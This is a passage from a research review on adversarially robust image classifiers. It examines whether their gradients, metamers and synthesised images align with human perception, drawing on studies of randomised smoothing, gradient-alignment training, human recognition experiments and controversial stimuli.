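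Their artificial dataset suggests a reason. The input gradient of a linear classifier is proportional to its weights, so a standard classifier's map would be spread thinly over thousands of weak coordinates, while a robust classifier's map would have a single bright spot at *x₁*. A clean map therefore shows that training has removed many weak features, but not that people use the features that remain.

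A gradient describes only the effect of tiny changes to the input, so Tsipras and colleagues studied larger changes by running PGD with perturbation limits far above those used in training.

| Dataset | Norm | Budget in training | Budget for the pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ | 0.016 (4/255) | 0.125 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2 | 0.314 | 4.7 |
| Restricted ImageNet | ℓ∞ | 0.005 | 0.25 |
| Restricted ImageNet | ℓ2 | 1 | 40 |

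An ℓ2 budget of 40, spread evenly over a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, changes every value by about 26/255, which is easily visible. The attack had no target class and only raised the loss for the correct label. Attacking a standard network produced what looked like a noisy version of the photograph, while attacking a robust network often produced what looked like an object of another class. Blending the original and the altered image in varying proportions gave a fairly plausible transition from one class to the other.

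These images don't follow from robustness alone, because the training objective covers changes of up to 0.314 on CIFAR-10 and does not determine how the gradient behaves at fifteen times that distance. Tsipras and colleagues' argument for human likeness doesn't predict the images either, since it concerns only the small changes that people overlook. They called the experiments exploratory.

Some defences appear to work only because their gradients are useless to an attacker. Synthesised images help check for this problem. If following a network's gradient turns an image of a dog into something like a cat, the network's apparent robustness is less likely to come from useless gradients.

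### Inverting and visualising the representation

Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, studied the representation rather than the loss. They trained ResNet-50 networks on Restricted ImageNet and on the full ImageNet, with and without ℓ2 adversarial training. They then inverted the penultimate layer's representation of a target photograph by altering an unrelated source photograph to match that representation, which produced a model metamer of the target. With a standard network, the result tended to look almost exactly like the source. With a robust network, it shared the target's main features, though not every detail, and did so from different sources. Inverting the robust representation also worked when starting from random noise, and when the target was a structured random pattern or a photograph from a class absent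 from the training set. The robust representation therefore keeps much visual information that isn't needed to distinguish the nine classes of Restricted ImageNet.

Engstrom and colleagues also compared the networks without relying on human visual judgement. They limited how far the source image could move, then measured how close its representation could get to the target's. The standard network's representation came close after a small change to the image, but the robust network's did not until the permitted change was much larger than the limit used in its training. An attacker therefore can't make one image imitate another in a robust representation with only a small change, but this result doesn't show whether a person would recognise the inverted image.

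They also inverted points on the straight line between the representations of two photographs. The resulting images changed gradually from one photograph to the other, without the double-exposure effect of blending pixels.

Feature visualisation aims to find out what a single neuron responds to. Engstrom and colleagues changed an image to maximise one coordinate of the representation. In the robust network, maximising a given coordinate produced the same recognisable pattern from different starting images, including noise. The test photographs that activated the coordinate most also contained the pattern. In the standard network, the result was usually meaningless. The researchers could also add stripes or red limbs to a photograph while keeping the rest of its content, by stopping as soon as the chosen coordinate exceeded all the others.

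Researchers who visualise standard networks usually add a preference for natural-looking images, or shift the image randomly between steps. Engstrom and colleagues did not need either technique to visualise robust networks. They judged the robust network's pictures more recognisable than a standard VGG16's, even when only the VGG16's were made with random shifts and rotations.

The difference is striking, and many of the images and coordinates were chosen at random, which reduced the risk of flattering examples. Judging the examples is still subjective, though. The evidence is a set of images, with no count of how many coordinates have a pattern that people can name. The layout also favours the robust network, because people find a resemblance more easily when they see the target next to its reconstruction than when they have to name the reconstruction alone. Later experiments test whether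 participants can name reconstructions without seeing the target.

### Robustness without adversarial training

If recognisable images come from robustness itself, other ways of making a network robust should produce them too. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, tested this with randomised smoothing, which replaces a network's class scores *f*(*x*) with their average over noisy copies of the image:

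$$\hat f_\sigma(x)=\mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)}\left[f(x+\varepsilon)\right]$$

Here ε is random noise and σ sets its strength. Smoothing comes with a guarantee that adversarial training lacks. If the highest average score is *p₁* and the next highest is *p₂*, no alteration with an ℓ2 length below

$$\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_1)-\Phi^{-1}(p_2)\right)$$

can change the label, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and scores of 0.90 and 0.05, the guaranteed distance is about 0.73. In practice the averages have to be estimated from samples, so the guarantee holds only with high probability.

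Kaur and colleagues used a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet photographs with added Gaussian noise but no adversarial attacks, and smoothed with σ = 0.5. Starting from a photograph, they took 300 PGD steps to raise the score of a target class, staying within an ℓ2 distance of 40 from the original. Each step used the average gradient over 20 noisy copies. The resulting images looked like the target class, as they did for an adversarially trained network, while a standard network produced only a grainy version of the photograph. The smoothed network also synthesised images from a random seed that had the rough statistics of a class, but these images often lacked overall coherence. For example, one solar dish consisted of several overlapping dishes.

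Adversarial training is therefore not necessary for what Kaur and colleagues called perceptually aligned gradients. How good the images look is only loosely connected to how robust the network is. With σ = 0.25, the procedure scattered features of the target class over the picture, and with σ = 1 it tended to draw one coherent object. But Kaur and colleagues saw no large difference in the images when they switched to a base network trained adversarially for smoothing, which has much better guaranteed accuracy.

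Kaur and colleagues made some choices based on how the images looked. They tried two objectives and kept the one whose images looked more like the target class. They also used a step size of 2.8 for the standard network and 0.7 for the robust ones. These choices are sensible for producing images, but they make the comparison less controlled. Averaging over noise might also clean up the gradients regardless of what the base network has learned. That is probably a small part of the effect, since using a single noisy copy per step gave images that were only a little less developed.

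### Training for aligned gradients

Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, reversed the question. They trained networks to have aligned gradients, without showing them any attacked or noisy images, and then measured robustness. Their loss was

$$L_{\text{CE}}(x,y)+\lambda\sum_{t=1}^{C}\Big(1-\cos\big(\nabla_x f_t(x),\,g_t(x)\big)\Big)$$

The first term is the ordinary cross-entropy. The second compares the gradient of each class score *fₜ* with a target direction *gₜ*, which should point from the image towards class *t*. λ weights this comparison, and *C* is the number of classes.

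No dataset supplies the target directions, so Ganz and colleagues tried four substitutes. Three subtract the current image from an image that represents the class: an arbitrary training image from the class, the mean of all its training images, or the one nearest to the current image. The fourth uses a diffusion model, which estimates how to change a noisy image to make it more probable. Subtracting the estimate made without specifying a class from the estimate made for class *t* gives a direction that makes class *t* more probable. The table gives their results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, measured with AutoAttack.

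| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ℓ2, ε = 0.5 | Robust accuracy, ℓ∞, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Aligned to one image | 79.5% | 46.6% | 13.5% |
| Aligned to the class mean | 81.4% | 47.3% | 11.2% |
| Aligned to the nearest image | 80.7% | 42.1% | 7.5% |
| Aligned to the diffusion model | 78.6% | 55.4% | 24.0% |
| Adversarial, ℓ2 | 86.8% | 60.8% | 19.6% |
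| Adversarial, ℓ∞ | 82.5% | 56.6% | 37.6% |

All four substitutes made the network much more robust but considerably reduced its clean accuracy. When the ℓ2 budget doubled to 1, the network aligned to the diffusion model kept 30.4% accuracy and the ℓ2 adversarially trained one kept 18.8%. The method did especially well on STL, which has only 5,000 training images. There, alignment to the diffusion model gave 74.8% clean accuracy and 66.0% robust accuracy under the ℓ2 attack, compared with 55.0% and 46.0% for adversarial training.

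The choice of target direction mattered more for a vision transformer on CIFAR-10. Alignment to the diffusion model gave it 61.0% robust accuracy under the ℓ2 attack, compared with 43.0% for ℓ2 adversarial training. The three simpler substitutes gave 14% to 15%. Raising λ made the network more robust and the synthesised images more recognisable, though Ganz and colleagues judged recognisability by eye, as the earlier studies had.

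It's less certain that the resemblance to human perception makes these networks robust. A class mean is a blurred image, so a gradient that points towards it consists largely of broad, smooth patterns and contains little of the faint patterns that attacks exploit. Other smooth directions might protect the network equally well even if they meant nothing to a person, and training with them would be a useful control.

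The diffusion targets approximate the gradients of a classifier for noisy images, which is close to the type of classifier that Kaur and colleagues had found to have aligned gradients. Matching these targets may simply transfer that classifier's robustness to the new network. The experiments show convincingly that shaping a network's gradients can make it robust, but they don't establish whether the gradients have to align with human perception.

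### Robustness off the data manifold

Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, pointed out that researchers had used the term "perceptually aligned gradients" for several observations: that gradient maps highlight the object, that following the gradient produces an image of a class, and that averaging gradients over noise makes the map look sharper. They proposed a common explanation for these observations.

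Photographs fill only a tiny part of the space of possible images. Srinivas and colleagues treated that part as a curved surface with few dimensions, called the data manifold. From any photograph, some directions run along the surface towards other plausible photographs, and the rest lead away from it into noise. They proved that a gradient lies close to the surface exactly when the network is relatively insensitive to changes that leave it. For very small random noise *u*, with *u*-off as the part of the noise that leaves the surface,

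$$\frac{\lVert\nabla_{\text{off}}f(x)\rVert^2}{\lVert\nabla f(x)\rVert^2}=\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x+u_{\text{off}})-f(x))^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x+u)-f(x))^2\big]}$$

Suppose images have two pixels and all real ones lie on a horizontal line. If a network's gradient is 3 along the line and 1 perpendicular to it, the left side is 1/(9 + 1), or 0.1. Noise of variance σ² in each direction it acts produces a mean squared change in the output of σ² when it acts only perpendicular to the line, and 10σ² when it acts in both directions, so the right side is also 0.1. If the gradient were 1 along the line and 3 perpendicular to it, both sides would be 0.9, and the gradient map would be mostly noise.

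Adversarial training penalises sensitivity in every direction, so it isn't obvious why it should favour directions along the surface. Srinivas and colleagues argue that a classifier needs some sensitivity there to tell the classes apart, and that the ordinary loss preserves it. Away from the surface there are no training images, so nothing counteracts the penalty. They acknowledge that they have no rigorous proof of this step.

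Their experiments support it. They trained ResNet18 networks on CIFAR-10 with several robustness methods, each at a range of strengths and with ten random seeds. To estimate the surface, they used an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them. As training put more weight on robustness, sensitivity away from the surface fell steadily, while sensitivity along it stayed about the same at first. With still more weight on robustness, sensitivity along the surface also fell, and clean accuracy dropped steeply.

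Srinivas and colleagues also scored the gradients instead of relying on a researcher's judgement. They compared each network's gradient with the direction in which a diffusion model would change the image to make it more probable for its class. They measured the similarity with LPIPS, which is based on the activations of AlexNet, an older classifier. Similarity rose with robustness, peaked at an intermediate level and then fell. The same pattern appeared on ImageNet pictures reduced to 64 by 64 pixels. If the score is right, the most robust network doesn't have the most human-looking gradients. Ganz and colleagues saw alignment and robustness rise together, which is compatible with this result if their networks had not yet reached the peak.

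The score has its own weaknesses. LPIPS matched people's judgements well in earlier work, but here it compares a gradient with a diffusion model's output, and neither is a photograph. The diffusion model's direction also covers the whole picture, including the background, whereas the theory predicts that an ideal gradient highlights only the parts that determine the label. Srinivas and colleagues tested that prediction separately on handwritten digits with an irrelevant letter "A" added to each picture. A standard network was already less sensitive to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, and adversarial training increased the difference considerably.

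The link to human perception remains a hypothesis in this theory. The best possible classifier for a dataset uses whatever predicts the label there. If a red dot marked most of the cat images, the classifier's gradient would highlight the dot, and that gradient would count as aligned under the theory. The theory therefore explains why robust gradients should reflect the dataset, but they will match human perception only to the extent that people rely on the same patterns.

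### What else a network confidently assigns to a class

The pictures so far show where a search leads from a chosen starting point. They don't show what else the same network would accept as a cat. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, tried to describe the whole set of images that a network confidently assigns to a class *c*. They call this set the network's perceptual manifold:

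$$\left\{x\in[0,1]^D\;:\;p(c\mid x)>0.9\right\}$$

*D* is the number of pixel values, 3,072 for CIFAR-10, and *p*(*c* | *x*) is the probability that the network assigns to class *c* for image *x*. To sample the set, Salvatore and colleagues started from random noise and changed the pixels by gradient ascent to raise the log-probability of the class, keeping the values clipped to between 0 and 1. They stopped when the probability exceeded 0.9. They repeated this from new noise to collect up to a million samples.

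They then measured in how many directions the samples vary, using the participation ratio:

$$d_{\text{PR}}=\frac{\left(\sum_j\lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j\lambda_j^2}$$

The λⱼ are the variances of the samples along their principal directions, which are uncorrelated with each other. If three directions have variances of 4, 1 and 1, the ratio is (4 + 1 + 1)²/(16 + 1 + 1) = 36/18, or 2. It would be 3 if the variances were equal and 1 if all the variance were in one direction.

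For a standard Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10, the participation ratio was about 3,060 out of a maximum of 3,072. For ordinary photographs of one class, it was about 10. Salvatore and colleagues also measured robust networks from RobustBench, a public leaderboard. Across 18 networks, the ratio fell as robust accuracy rose, but even the most robust ones still had a ratio of about 250. On ImageNet, using nine classes and a threshold of 0.8, a standard ResNet-50 had a ratio of over 130,000 out of 150,528, while photographs had a ratio of about 20. More robust networks again had lower ratios than less robust ones.

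They proposed that this explains adversarial examples. A set that extends in nearly every direction passes close to every image, so a small change can reach it. In a simplified model where the set is an ellipsoid with *d* dimensions, the expected squared distance from a random image includes a term (*D* − *d*)/6. This term is about 510 when *d* is 10, and 2 when *d* is 3,060. As the model predicts, the search had to travel further from the starting noise to reach the sets of the more robust networks.

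The samples are the most direct evidence about likeness to human perception. Nearly all looked like noise. A network with 43.2% robust accuracy had participation ratios from about 1,400 for dogs to 3,000 for frogs, and none of its samples was recognisable. In samples from a network with 60.0% robust accuracy, the researchers could recognise dogs and horses, whose participation ratios were about 300. At 71.1%, they could recognise horses, dogs and deer, whose ratios were 140, 133 and 80. On ImageNet, samples from the more robust networks began to show textures and parts of objects.

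This seems to conflict with the clear images that Engstrom and colleagues obtained, some of which also started from noise. But they matched every activation in a layer, whereas Salvatore and colleagues fixed only one class probability, which leaves the image much freer to vary. The networks also differed, since Engstrom and colleagues used ℓ2 training and Salvatore and colleagues used networks ranked by ℓ∞ robustness. A robust representation can evidently contain a lot of recognisable detail while the classifier on top of it still puts images in classes where no person would put them. This is strong evidence that current robust networks do not classify images as people do, although the researchers themselves again judged what was recognisable.

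The measured dimensions may not represent the whole set, because the samples lie where a search from noise first enters it. A million images of random noise would have a measured participation ratio of about 3,063 at CIFAR-10 size and about 131,000 at ImageNet size. These values nearly match those for the standard networks, which suggests that the search stopped very near its starting points. The result supports the claim that the set is close to everything, but it is weak evidence about the set's overall shape.

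The comparison with people is also uneven. Salvatore and colleagues searched for all the images a network would accept, but used only existing photographs to represent human perception. A person will confidently see a cat in a drawing, or in a photograph with static added to every pixel. The set of images that people would accept must therefore vary in many more directions than the reported 10.

The fixed threshold may account for part of the trend across networks. Robust networks typically give only 60% to 70% probability to CIFAR-10 photographs they classify correctly, while standard ones often give 95% or more. A threshold of 0.9 therefore excludes most real photographs from a robust network's set and makes that set harder to reach. The sampling also differed between networks, because Salvatore and colleagues sometimes had to add noise or momentum to the search, mostly for the more robust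 networks.

Even a perfectly measured trend would not show that adversarial training lowers the dimension. The networks on the leaderboard differ in architecture and training method, and some of the best ones learned from extra images generated by diffusion models. Any of these differences could affect both robustness and dimension. Networks that share an architecture and training data but have different budgets, like those Klabunde and colleagues compared, would allow a cleaner test.

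## Experiments in which people judge images made from a network

Researchers who judge their own synthesised images already know what each image should show, so several groups have asked participants to name the images, match them to photographs or choose their categories. Participants do much better with images from robust networks than with images from standard networks of the same architecture. The size of the advantage depends on the task and on how the researchers made the images.

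### Naming a metamer

Feather and colleagues showed model metamers to people who had not seen the original photographs. They chose 400 ImageNet photographs from 16 everyday categories, such as bear, clock and truck, and made metamers for several layers of each network. Participants saw each image for 300 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern, and then clicked one of 16 category icons, so random guesses would be correct 6.25% of the time. About 20 people took part in each experiment. In a laboratory version of the task, people named 89% of ordinary photographs correctly, and the online participants did at least as well.

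For ten standard networks, metamers from early layers look almost like the original photographs, and people could easily name them. Recognition fell for metamers from later layers and was near chance for the last ones, although the networks still gave these metamers the right label. The wrong answers had no reliable pattern, which suggests that participants were guessing rather than seeing some other object in the noise. Recognition fell in the same way for networks trained without labels.

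Feather and colleagues then compared standard and robust versions of ResNet50 and AlexNet, with 20 participants for each architecture. Every variant of adversarial training made metamers from deep layers easier to name, which the min-max objective does not guarantee. The effect was very consistent across participants. Metamers from the late layers of robust networks were still harder to name than ordinary photographs. Having only 16 answers to choose from also makes every network's metamers seem more recognizable than they are, since people can sometimes pick the right category for a badly distorted image.

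Neither exposure to altered images nor a preference for smooth images is enough to explain the gain. Feather and colleagues trained control networks on changes of the same size in random directions, which brought no comparable benefit. Kaur and colleagues did obtain recognisable images from a network trained with random noise, but their noise was far stronger. At σ = 0.5 it has a typical ℓ2 length of about 194, compared with 3 for the changes used to train one of the ResNet50s in the metamer study. Adding a preference for smooth images to the procedure for generating metamers made those of a standard AlexNet easier to name, but not as easy as those of a robust AlexNet.

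Feather and colleagues also applied this method to sound, making metamers of two-second speech recordings from networks that recognise words. Participants had to identify the word in the middle of each clip from a list of 793, so chance was about 0.1%. Recognition again fell steeply for metamers made from the late layers of standard networks. Adversarial training on changes to the sound wave improved recognition for four of five networks. Training on changes to the cochleagram, a record of how much energy each frequency band contains over time, helped more. The kind of change a network learns to resist therefore affects how human its invariances become, and changes to single pixel values may not be the best choice for images.

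A more robust network does not reliably have more recognisable metamers. Across 26 vision networks, the rank correlation between robustness and recognisability was 0.73, but mostly because adversarially trained networks were higher on both measures than the rest. In a separate set of 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation was 0.31 and not statistically significant. With so few networks, the true correlation could be anywhere from zero to fairly strong.

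Two modified AlexNets, LowpassAlexNet and VOneAlexNet, were equally robust, and both were more robust than an ordinary AlexNet. LowpassAlexNet smooths its activations before reducing their resolution, and VOneAlexNet begins with fixed filters and added noise modelled on the brain's primary visual cortex. People recognised LowpassAlexNet's metamers much more often than VOneAlexNet's, mainly those from the middle layers. Robustness alone therefore doesn't determine whether people can recognise a network's metamers.

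### Metamers that other networks cannot recognise

Feather and colleagues also tested each vision network's metamers on the other vision networks. Those networks mostly failed to recognise metamers from the late layers of a standard ResNet50, but did better with metamers from robust networks. Across 219 layers, the other networks' recognition rates correlated closely with people's. Part of this correlation arises because metamers from early layers resemble the photograph and are easy for both people and networks to recognise. The late-layer results suggest that when people fail to recognise a metamer, it is largely because of invariances specific to the network that produced it. Feather and colleagues concluded that adversarial training removes some of these invariances.

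If so, a metamer that fits several standard networks at once should be recognisable without any adversarial training. In *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*, Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025) tried this with four standard convolutional networks (AlexNet, ResNet18, ResNet50 and ConvNeXt). They switched to the next network every ten steps and matched layers up to 80% of the way through each one.

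The resulting metamers were recognisable even at the deepest of these layers, while those of a single standard network were not. Metamers made from several robust convolutional networks were clearer and looked more natural. This supports the view that standard networks already share many features and that adversarial training works partly by removing the faults that hide them. However, Lukas and colleagues judged the images with other networks and image-quality scores instead of people, and the method failed with four standard vision transformers.

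### Matching a reconstruction to its original

Nanda, Majumdar and colleagues (2023), in *Do Invariances in Deep Neural Networks Align with Human Perception?*, gave people an easier task than naming. Participants saw a metamer and chose whether it looked more like its target photograph or the random noise from which the procedure had started. If the metamer still looks like the noise, people will choose the photograph close to 0% of the time, whereas guessing would give 50%. In another task, participants matched each metamer to one of three photographs, so guessing would be correct 33% of the time. Three online workers completed each survey of 100 images. The table shows the results for metamers of the penultimate layer.

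| Dataset and training budget (ℓ2) | Architecture | Robust: chose photograph over noise | Robust: matched among three | Standard: chose photograph over noise | Standard: matched among three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ε = 1 | ResNet18 | 96.0% | 97.5% | 0.2% | 38.6% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 1 | VGG16 | 38.8% | 55.4% | 0.2% | 33.8% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 1 | InceptionV3 | 82.0% | 84.5% | 0.2% | 38.4% |
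| CIFAR-10, ε = 1 | DenseNet121 | 98.7% | 97.6% | 9.8% | 42.4% |
| ImageNet, ε = 3 | ResNet18 | 93.2% | 96.0% | 0.0% | 33.3% |
| ImageNet, ε = 3 | ResNet50 | 99.5% | 99.5% | 5.3% | 38.4% |
| ImageNet, ε = 3 | VGG16 | 95.5% | 91.8% | 0.0% | 34.0% |

On ImageNet, the gap between robust and standard networks is almost as large as it could be on these tests. Even when the three photographs were very similar, people matched 88% to 97% of the robust networks' metamers correctly. But the tests are lenient. A metamer only has to look more like its target than like noise or another photograph, so scores can approach 100% even though participants in Feather and colleagues' study had trouble naming such images.

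Metamers from the robust VGG16 on CIFAR-10 were much less recognisable than those from the other networks, although its robust accuracy of 48.4% was close to the ResNet18's 50.9%. This is further evidence that a network's robustness does not determine how recognisable its metamers are.

### How the loss changes the verdict

Earlier researchers had disagreed about whether the late layers of standard networks have human-like invariances. Nanda and colleagues traced the disagreement to the loss used to make the images. Some researchers add an extra term, *R*, to the usual metamer loss; without it, the results are ordinary metamers, like those in the surveys. A "human-leaning" *R* favours images that look natural. Nanda and colleagues obtained this effect by requiring the match to survive random changes in colour, scale and rotation. Their "adversarial" *R* favours images that look unlike the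 target, so the search is for an image that matches the target for the network but not for a person.

For the images made with an extra term, they used LPIPS, the network-based score of visual similarity, instead of participants to decide whether each image was closer to the photograph or to the starting noise. The table shows how often the photograph was closer, as a range across architectures.

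| Networks | No extra term | Human-leaning term | Adversarial term | Adversarial term, different starting noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, robust | 0.3–82.8% | 41.4–86.3% | 0.3–3.0% | 0–1.0% |
| CIFAR-10, standard | 0% | 21.1–26.6% | 0–1.3% | 0% |
| ImageNet, robust | 42.0–55.5% | 45.8–55.5% | 0.3–14.0% | 2.5–4.5% |
| ImageNet, standard | 0% | 0–17.0% | 0% | 3.0–3.5% |

Under the same loss, adversarially trained networks score clearly higher than standard ones when the loss has no extra term or has the human-leaning term. With the adversarial term, this advantage nearly disappears. Two robust ImageNet networks at first still scored 14% and 11% with this term, but their scores fell to 3.5% and 4.5% with different starting noise, barely above those of the standard networks.

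This worst-case result is weaker evidence about people than about LPIPS, because the search made images that LPIPS rates as dissimilar, and LPIPS was then used to judge them. LPIPS is itself a neural network, so the search may have exploited its faults. Even for the robust ResNet50's ordinary metamers, LPIPS chose the photograph only 54% of the time, compared with 99.5% for people. Nanda and colleagues reported that the adversarial images look nothing like their targets, but this was again the researchers' own judgement.

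In the STIR experiments on shared invariance, a similar search brought the score for two robust networks below 0.1, so a near-zero worst case is not unique to comparisons between networks and people. The adversarial images suggest that robust networks ignore some changes that people notice, but they don't show how often this happens. Nanda and colleagues recommend leaving out *R* when comparing networks, and without it most of the advantage of adversarial training remains.

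The advantage also depends on the rest of the training. With no extra term, the LPIPS score of a robust ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 was 76.5% when training included ordinary augmentation, such as flips, crops and colour changes, and 30.0% without it. On ImageNet, a form of adversarial training that takes less computation, with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, gave only 13% for a ResNet18 and 0% for a ResNet50. These low figures may be due to that form of training or to the strictness of the score, since Feather and colleagues' participants recognised metamers of ResNet50s trained against ℓ∞ attacks better than those of a standard ResNet50.

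### Likeness to peripheral vision

Robust features may most resemble human vision in the periphery, where it is least precise. Harrington and Deza (2022), in *Finding Biological Plausibility for Adversarially Robust Features via Metameric Tasks*, tested how well people could distinguish images synthesised from robust representations, non-robust representations and a texture-based model of peripheral vision. They concluded that robust representations capture peripheral vision better than non-robust ones, and about as well as the texture model. Matching peripheral vision is a narrower likeness than recognising objects as people do, because people see an object most clearly when they look straight at it.

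### Changing the category people report

Metamers test which changes a network ignores, while *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023) tested whether changes that strongly affect a network also affect people. The study used PGD to alter photographs, with gradients from one standard ResNet50 and three robust ones with ℓ2 training budgets of 1, 3 and 10. In all, 119 people took part online. They saw each image for 200 milliseconds and chose one of nine animal categories, so guessing would be right about 11% of the time.

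The main results concern image changes with an ℓ2 length of up to 30, ten times the usual training budget. A change of length 30, spread evenly over the image, alters each pixel value by about 20/255, which is visible. It is still small compared with the typical distance of 130 between two ImageNet photographs. Random noise of the same length does not change people's answers.

In one experiment, PGD changed images to make the network choose any incorrect category. At a budget of 30, changes made using the network trained with ε = 3 led people to choose a category other than the original in about 90% of their answers. Changes made using the standard network had very little effect. The 90% figure is hard to interpret on its own because a participant who saw nothing recognisable and guessed among nine categories would also miss the original one 89% of the time.

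The other experiment avoids this problem because it used PGD to push images toward a target category. At the same budget, people shown changes from the robust network reported that category about 60% of the time, compared with the 11% expected from guessing. Neither changes from the standard network nor blending the photograph with one from the target category had this effect. At a budget of 30, a typical blend can contain only about 23% of the second photograph, and people still saw the first. The robust network's gradient evidently concentrates the budget on the changes that matter most to people.

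Gaziv and colleagues repeated the targeted experiment with other starting images. The success rate was 51% for pictures of the same animals from a different source, 55% for miscellaneous pictures from the internet and social media, and 70% for random noise. In the experiment without a target, changing the viewing time from 100 to 800 milliseconds made little difference, so the effect doesn't depend on a brief glimpse.

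Image changes made from the network trained with ε = 3 influenced people more than those from the network trained with ε = 1, and were slightly more efficient than those from the network trained with ε = 10, reaching a 10% effect with a budget of 9 instead of 11. Networks trained against ℓ∞ attacks were considerably less effective than those trained against ℓ2 attacks. All of these networks were ResNet50s, so the best ε for training may differ for other architectures.

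Gaziv and colleagues show that a much smaller change than blending would suggest can make people see another animal, and that only robust networks are useful for finding such changes. They describe the changes as "wormholes" between categories and compare them to bugs in human vision. This comparison is questionable, because if PGD has turned a picture of a dog into a convincing picture of a cat, a person who answers "cat" has not made a mistake. The experiment measures whether people's answers change and has no independent standard for which answer is correct, so it doesn't show that people are vulnerable to imperceptible attacks.

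*Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations* (2025) extends the approach from people's reports to the activity of neurons.

### Shared sensitivities and category boundaries

These experiments show that robust networks and people respond to some of the same changes in images, but they don't show that the two categorize images in the same way. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* that a change can transfer from a network to people even if the two correspond only partly.

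Suppose a series of pictures changes gradually from a dog at 0 to a cat at 1, and a network switches its label at 0.3 while people switch at 0.6. PGD with a large budget will push a picture of a dog close to 1, where both the network and people label it a cat. The experiment succeeds even though they disagree about every picture between 0.3 and 0.6. Gaziv and colleagues found a difference of this kind. Images had to be changed about twice as much to shift people's answers as often as those of a second robust network, trained from a different initialisation.

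The network and people may also weigh features differently. Suppose a network gives fur texture twice as much weight as ears, while people rely on the ears. To raise the network's score for "cat", PGD will add both cat fur and cat ears, and people will respond to the ears. But if a picture combines a cat's ears with a dog's fur, the network will label it a dog and people will call it a cat. Nothing in PGD's objective favours this combination when the objective is only to raise one network's score. Controversial stimuli, which researchers optimise so that two models confidently disagree, can expose such conflicts.

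People differ in where they draw the boundaries between categories. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) starts from the hypothesis that images close to a network's category boundaries will look different to different people, and uses such images to study individual differences. A network could therefore disagree with the average participant on an ambiguous image and still agree with many individuals. The right baseline for a network's agreement with people is how well one person's answers predict another's.

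Recognisable metamers have a similar limitation. They show that people can still recognise an object after changes that the network ignores, but not that the network ignores every change that people ignore, such as a slight rotation of the whole picture. Searching for those changes in the same way would require computing metamers from a person's brain, and Feather and colleagues note that nobody has enough access to the brain's responses to do this. *MAME* describes another way to explore metamers, in which people's judgements guide the search.

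## Experiments in which people and networks judge the same images

The most direct way to compare human and network vision is to show both the same images and count how often their answers match. The result depends strongly on the images and the question. Adversarial training makes a network better at predicting which of two pictures people find more like a third. But when researchers build images that two robust classifiers label differently, neither classifier matches people's labels more often than a coin toss would.

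### Images built to make two networks disagree

Accurate classifiers give the same label to most photographs, so ordinary test images are poor evidence of which one works more like human vision. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, proposed building images on which two networks confidently disagree. Their search starts from random noise and changes the pixels to raise the score

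$$c(x)=\min\{\,p_A(a\mid x),\;1-p_A(b\mid x),\;p_B(b\mid x),\;1-p_B(a\mid x)\,\}$$

where network *A* should detect class *a* and network *B* class *b*. If *A* gives "7" a probability of 0.95 and "3" a probability of 0.10, while *B* gives "3" 0.80 and "7" 0.15, the four terms are 0.95, 0.90, 0.80 and 0.85, so the score is 0.80. Golan and colleagues counted an image as controversial from about 0.75.

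An attacker has to assume that altering an image leaves its true class unchanged, which is doubtful for changes as large as those Gaziv and colleagues made. Controversial stimuli, which two networks label differently, don't require this assumption. A person who chooses either label disagrees with the network that chose the other, and a person who recognizes nothing in the image disagrees with both.

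Golan and colleagues first compared nine models that classify handwritten digits. Thirty people rated how likely each digit was to be present in 720 controversial images and 100 ordinary ones. Each model's score was the correlation between its probabilities and each person's ratings. Because people's ratings differ, they also estimated a human noise ceiling, the highest correlation any model could reach. Its lower bound was the average correlation between one person's ratings and the mean ratings of everyone else.

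Images made so that two standard networks would disagree about the label usually looked meaningless, even when one of the networks had been trained on many pictures without digits. When one of the networks had been trained against ℓ2 attacks, the images contained traces of recognisable digits, and people tended to choose the same label as that network. It ranked fourth of the nine models at predicting people's ratings. The network trained against ℓ∞ attacks was in the group that predicted the ratings significantly worse.

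The two robust networks, each trained against a different type of attack, did better on CIFAR-10. Sixty people rated 420 controversial images and 60 ordinary ones, and the robust networks predicted their ratings better than every standard network and almost as well as the best of the seven models, the Joint Energy Model. That model learns both to label images and to estimate how probable an image is. It has the same architecture as one of the standard networks, but the extra task makes it harder to attack. Adversarial training is therefore not the only way to bring a classifier's judgments closer to people's. On the ordinary images, a standard VGG-16 pretrained on ImageNet predicted the ratings best. No model reached the noise ceiling on either dataset.

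These rankings depend on which models were tested. Seven models form 21 pairs, with 20 images per pair, so only 120 of the 420 images were designed around any given model's predictions. The other 300 were designed around faults of the other models. The instructions may also have affected the rankings. In pilot runs, some people gave zero to every unnatural image, so the researchers told the CIFAR-10 participants that each image contained a hint of at least one category, and offered a bonus for detecting objects that were hard to recognise.

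### Dividing two robust ImageNet classifiers

Reznik and colleagues point out that in the earlier experiments, the images on which two robust networks disagreed were often unrecognisable. Confidently labelling an image with no recognisable object is clearly unlike human vision. However, it is weaker evidence about how a network distinguishes cats from dogs, because a classifier learns to tell objects apart but does not learn to reject pictures without objects.

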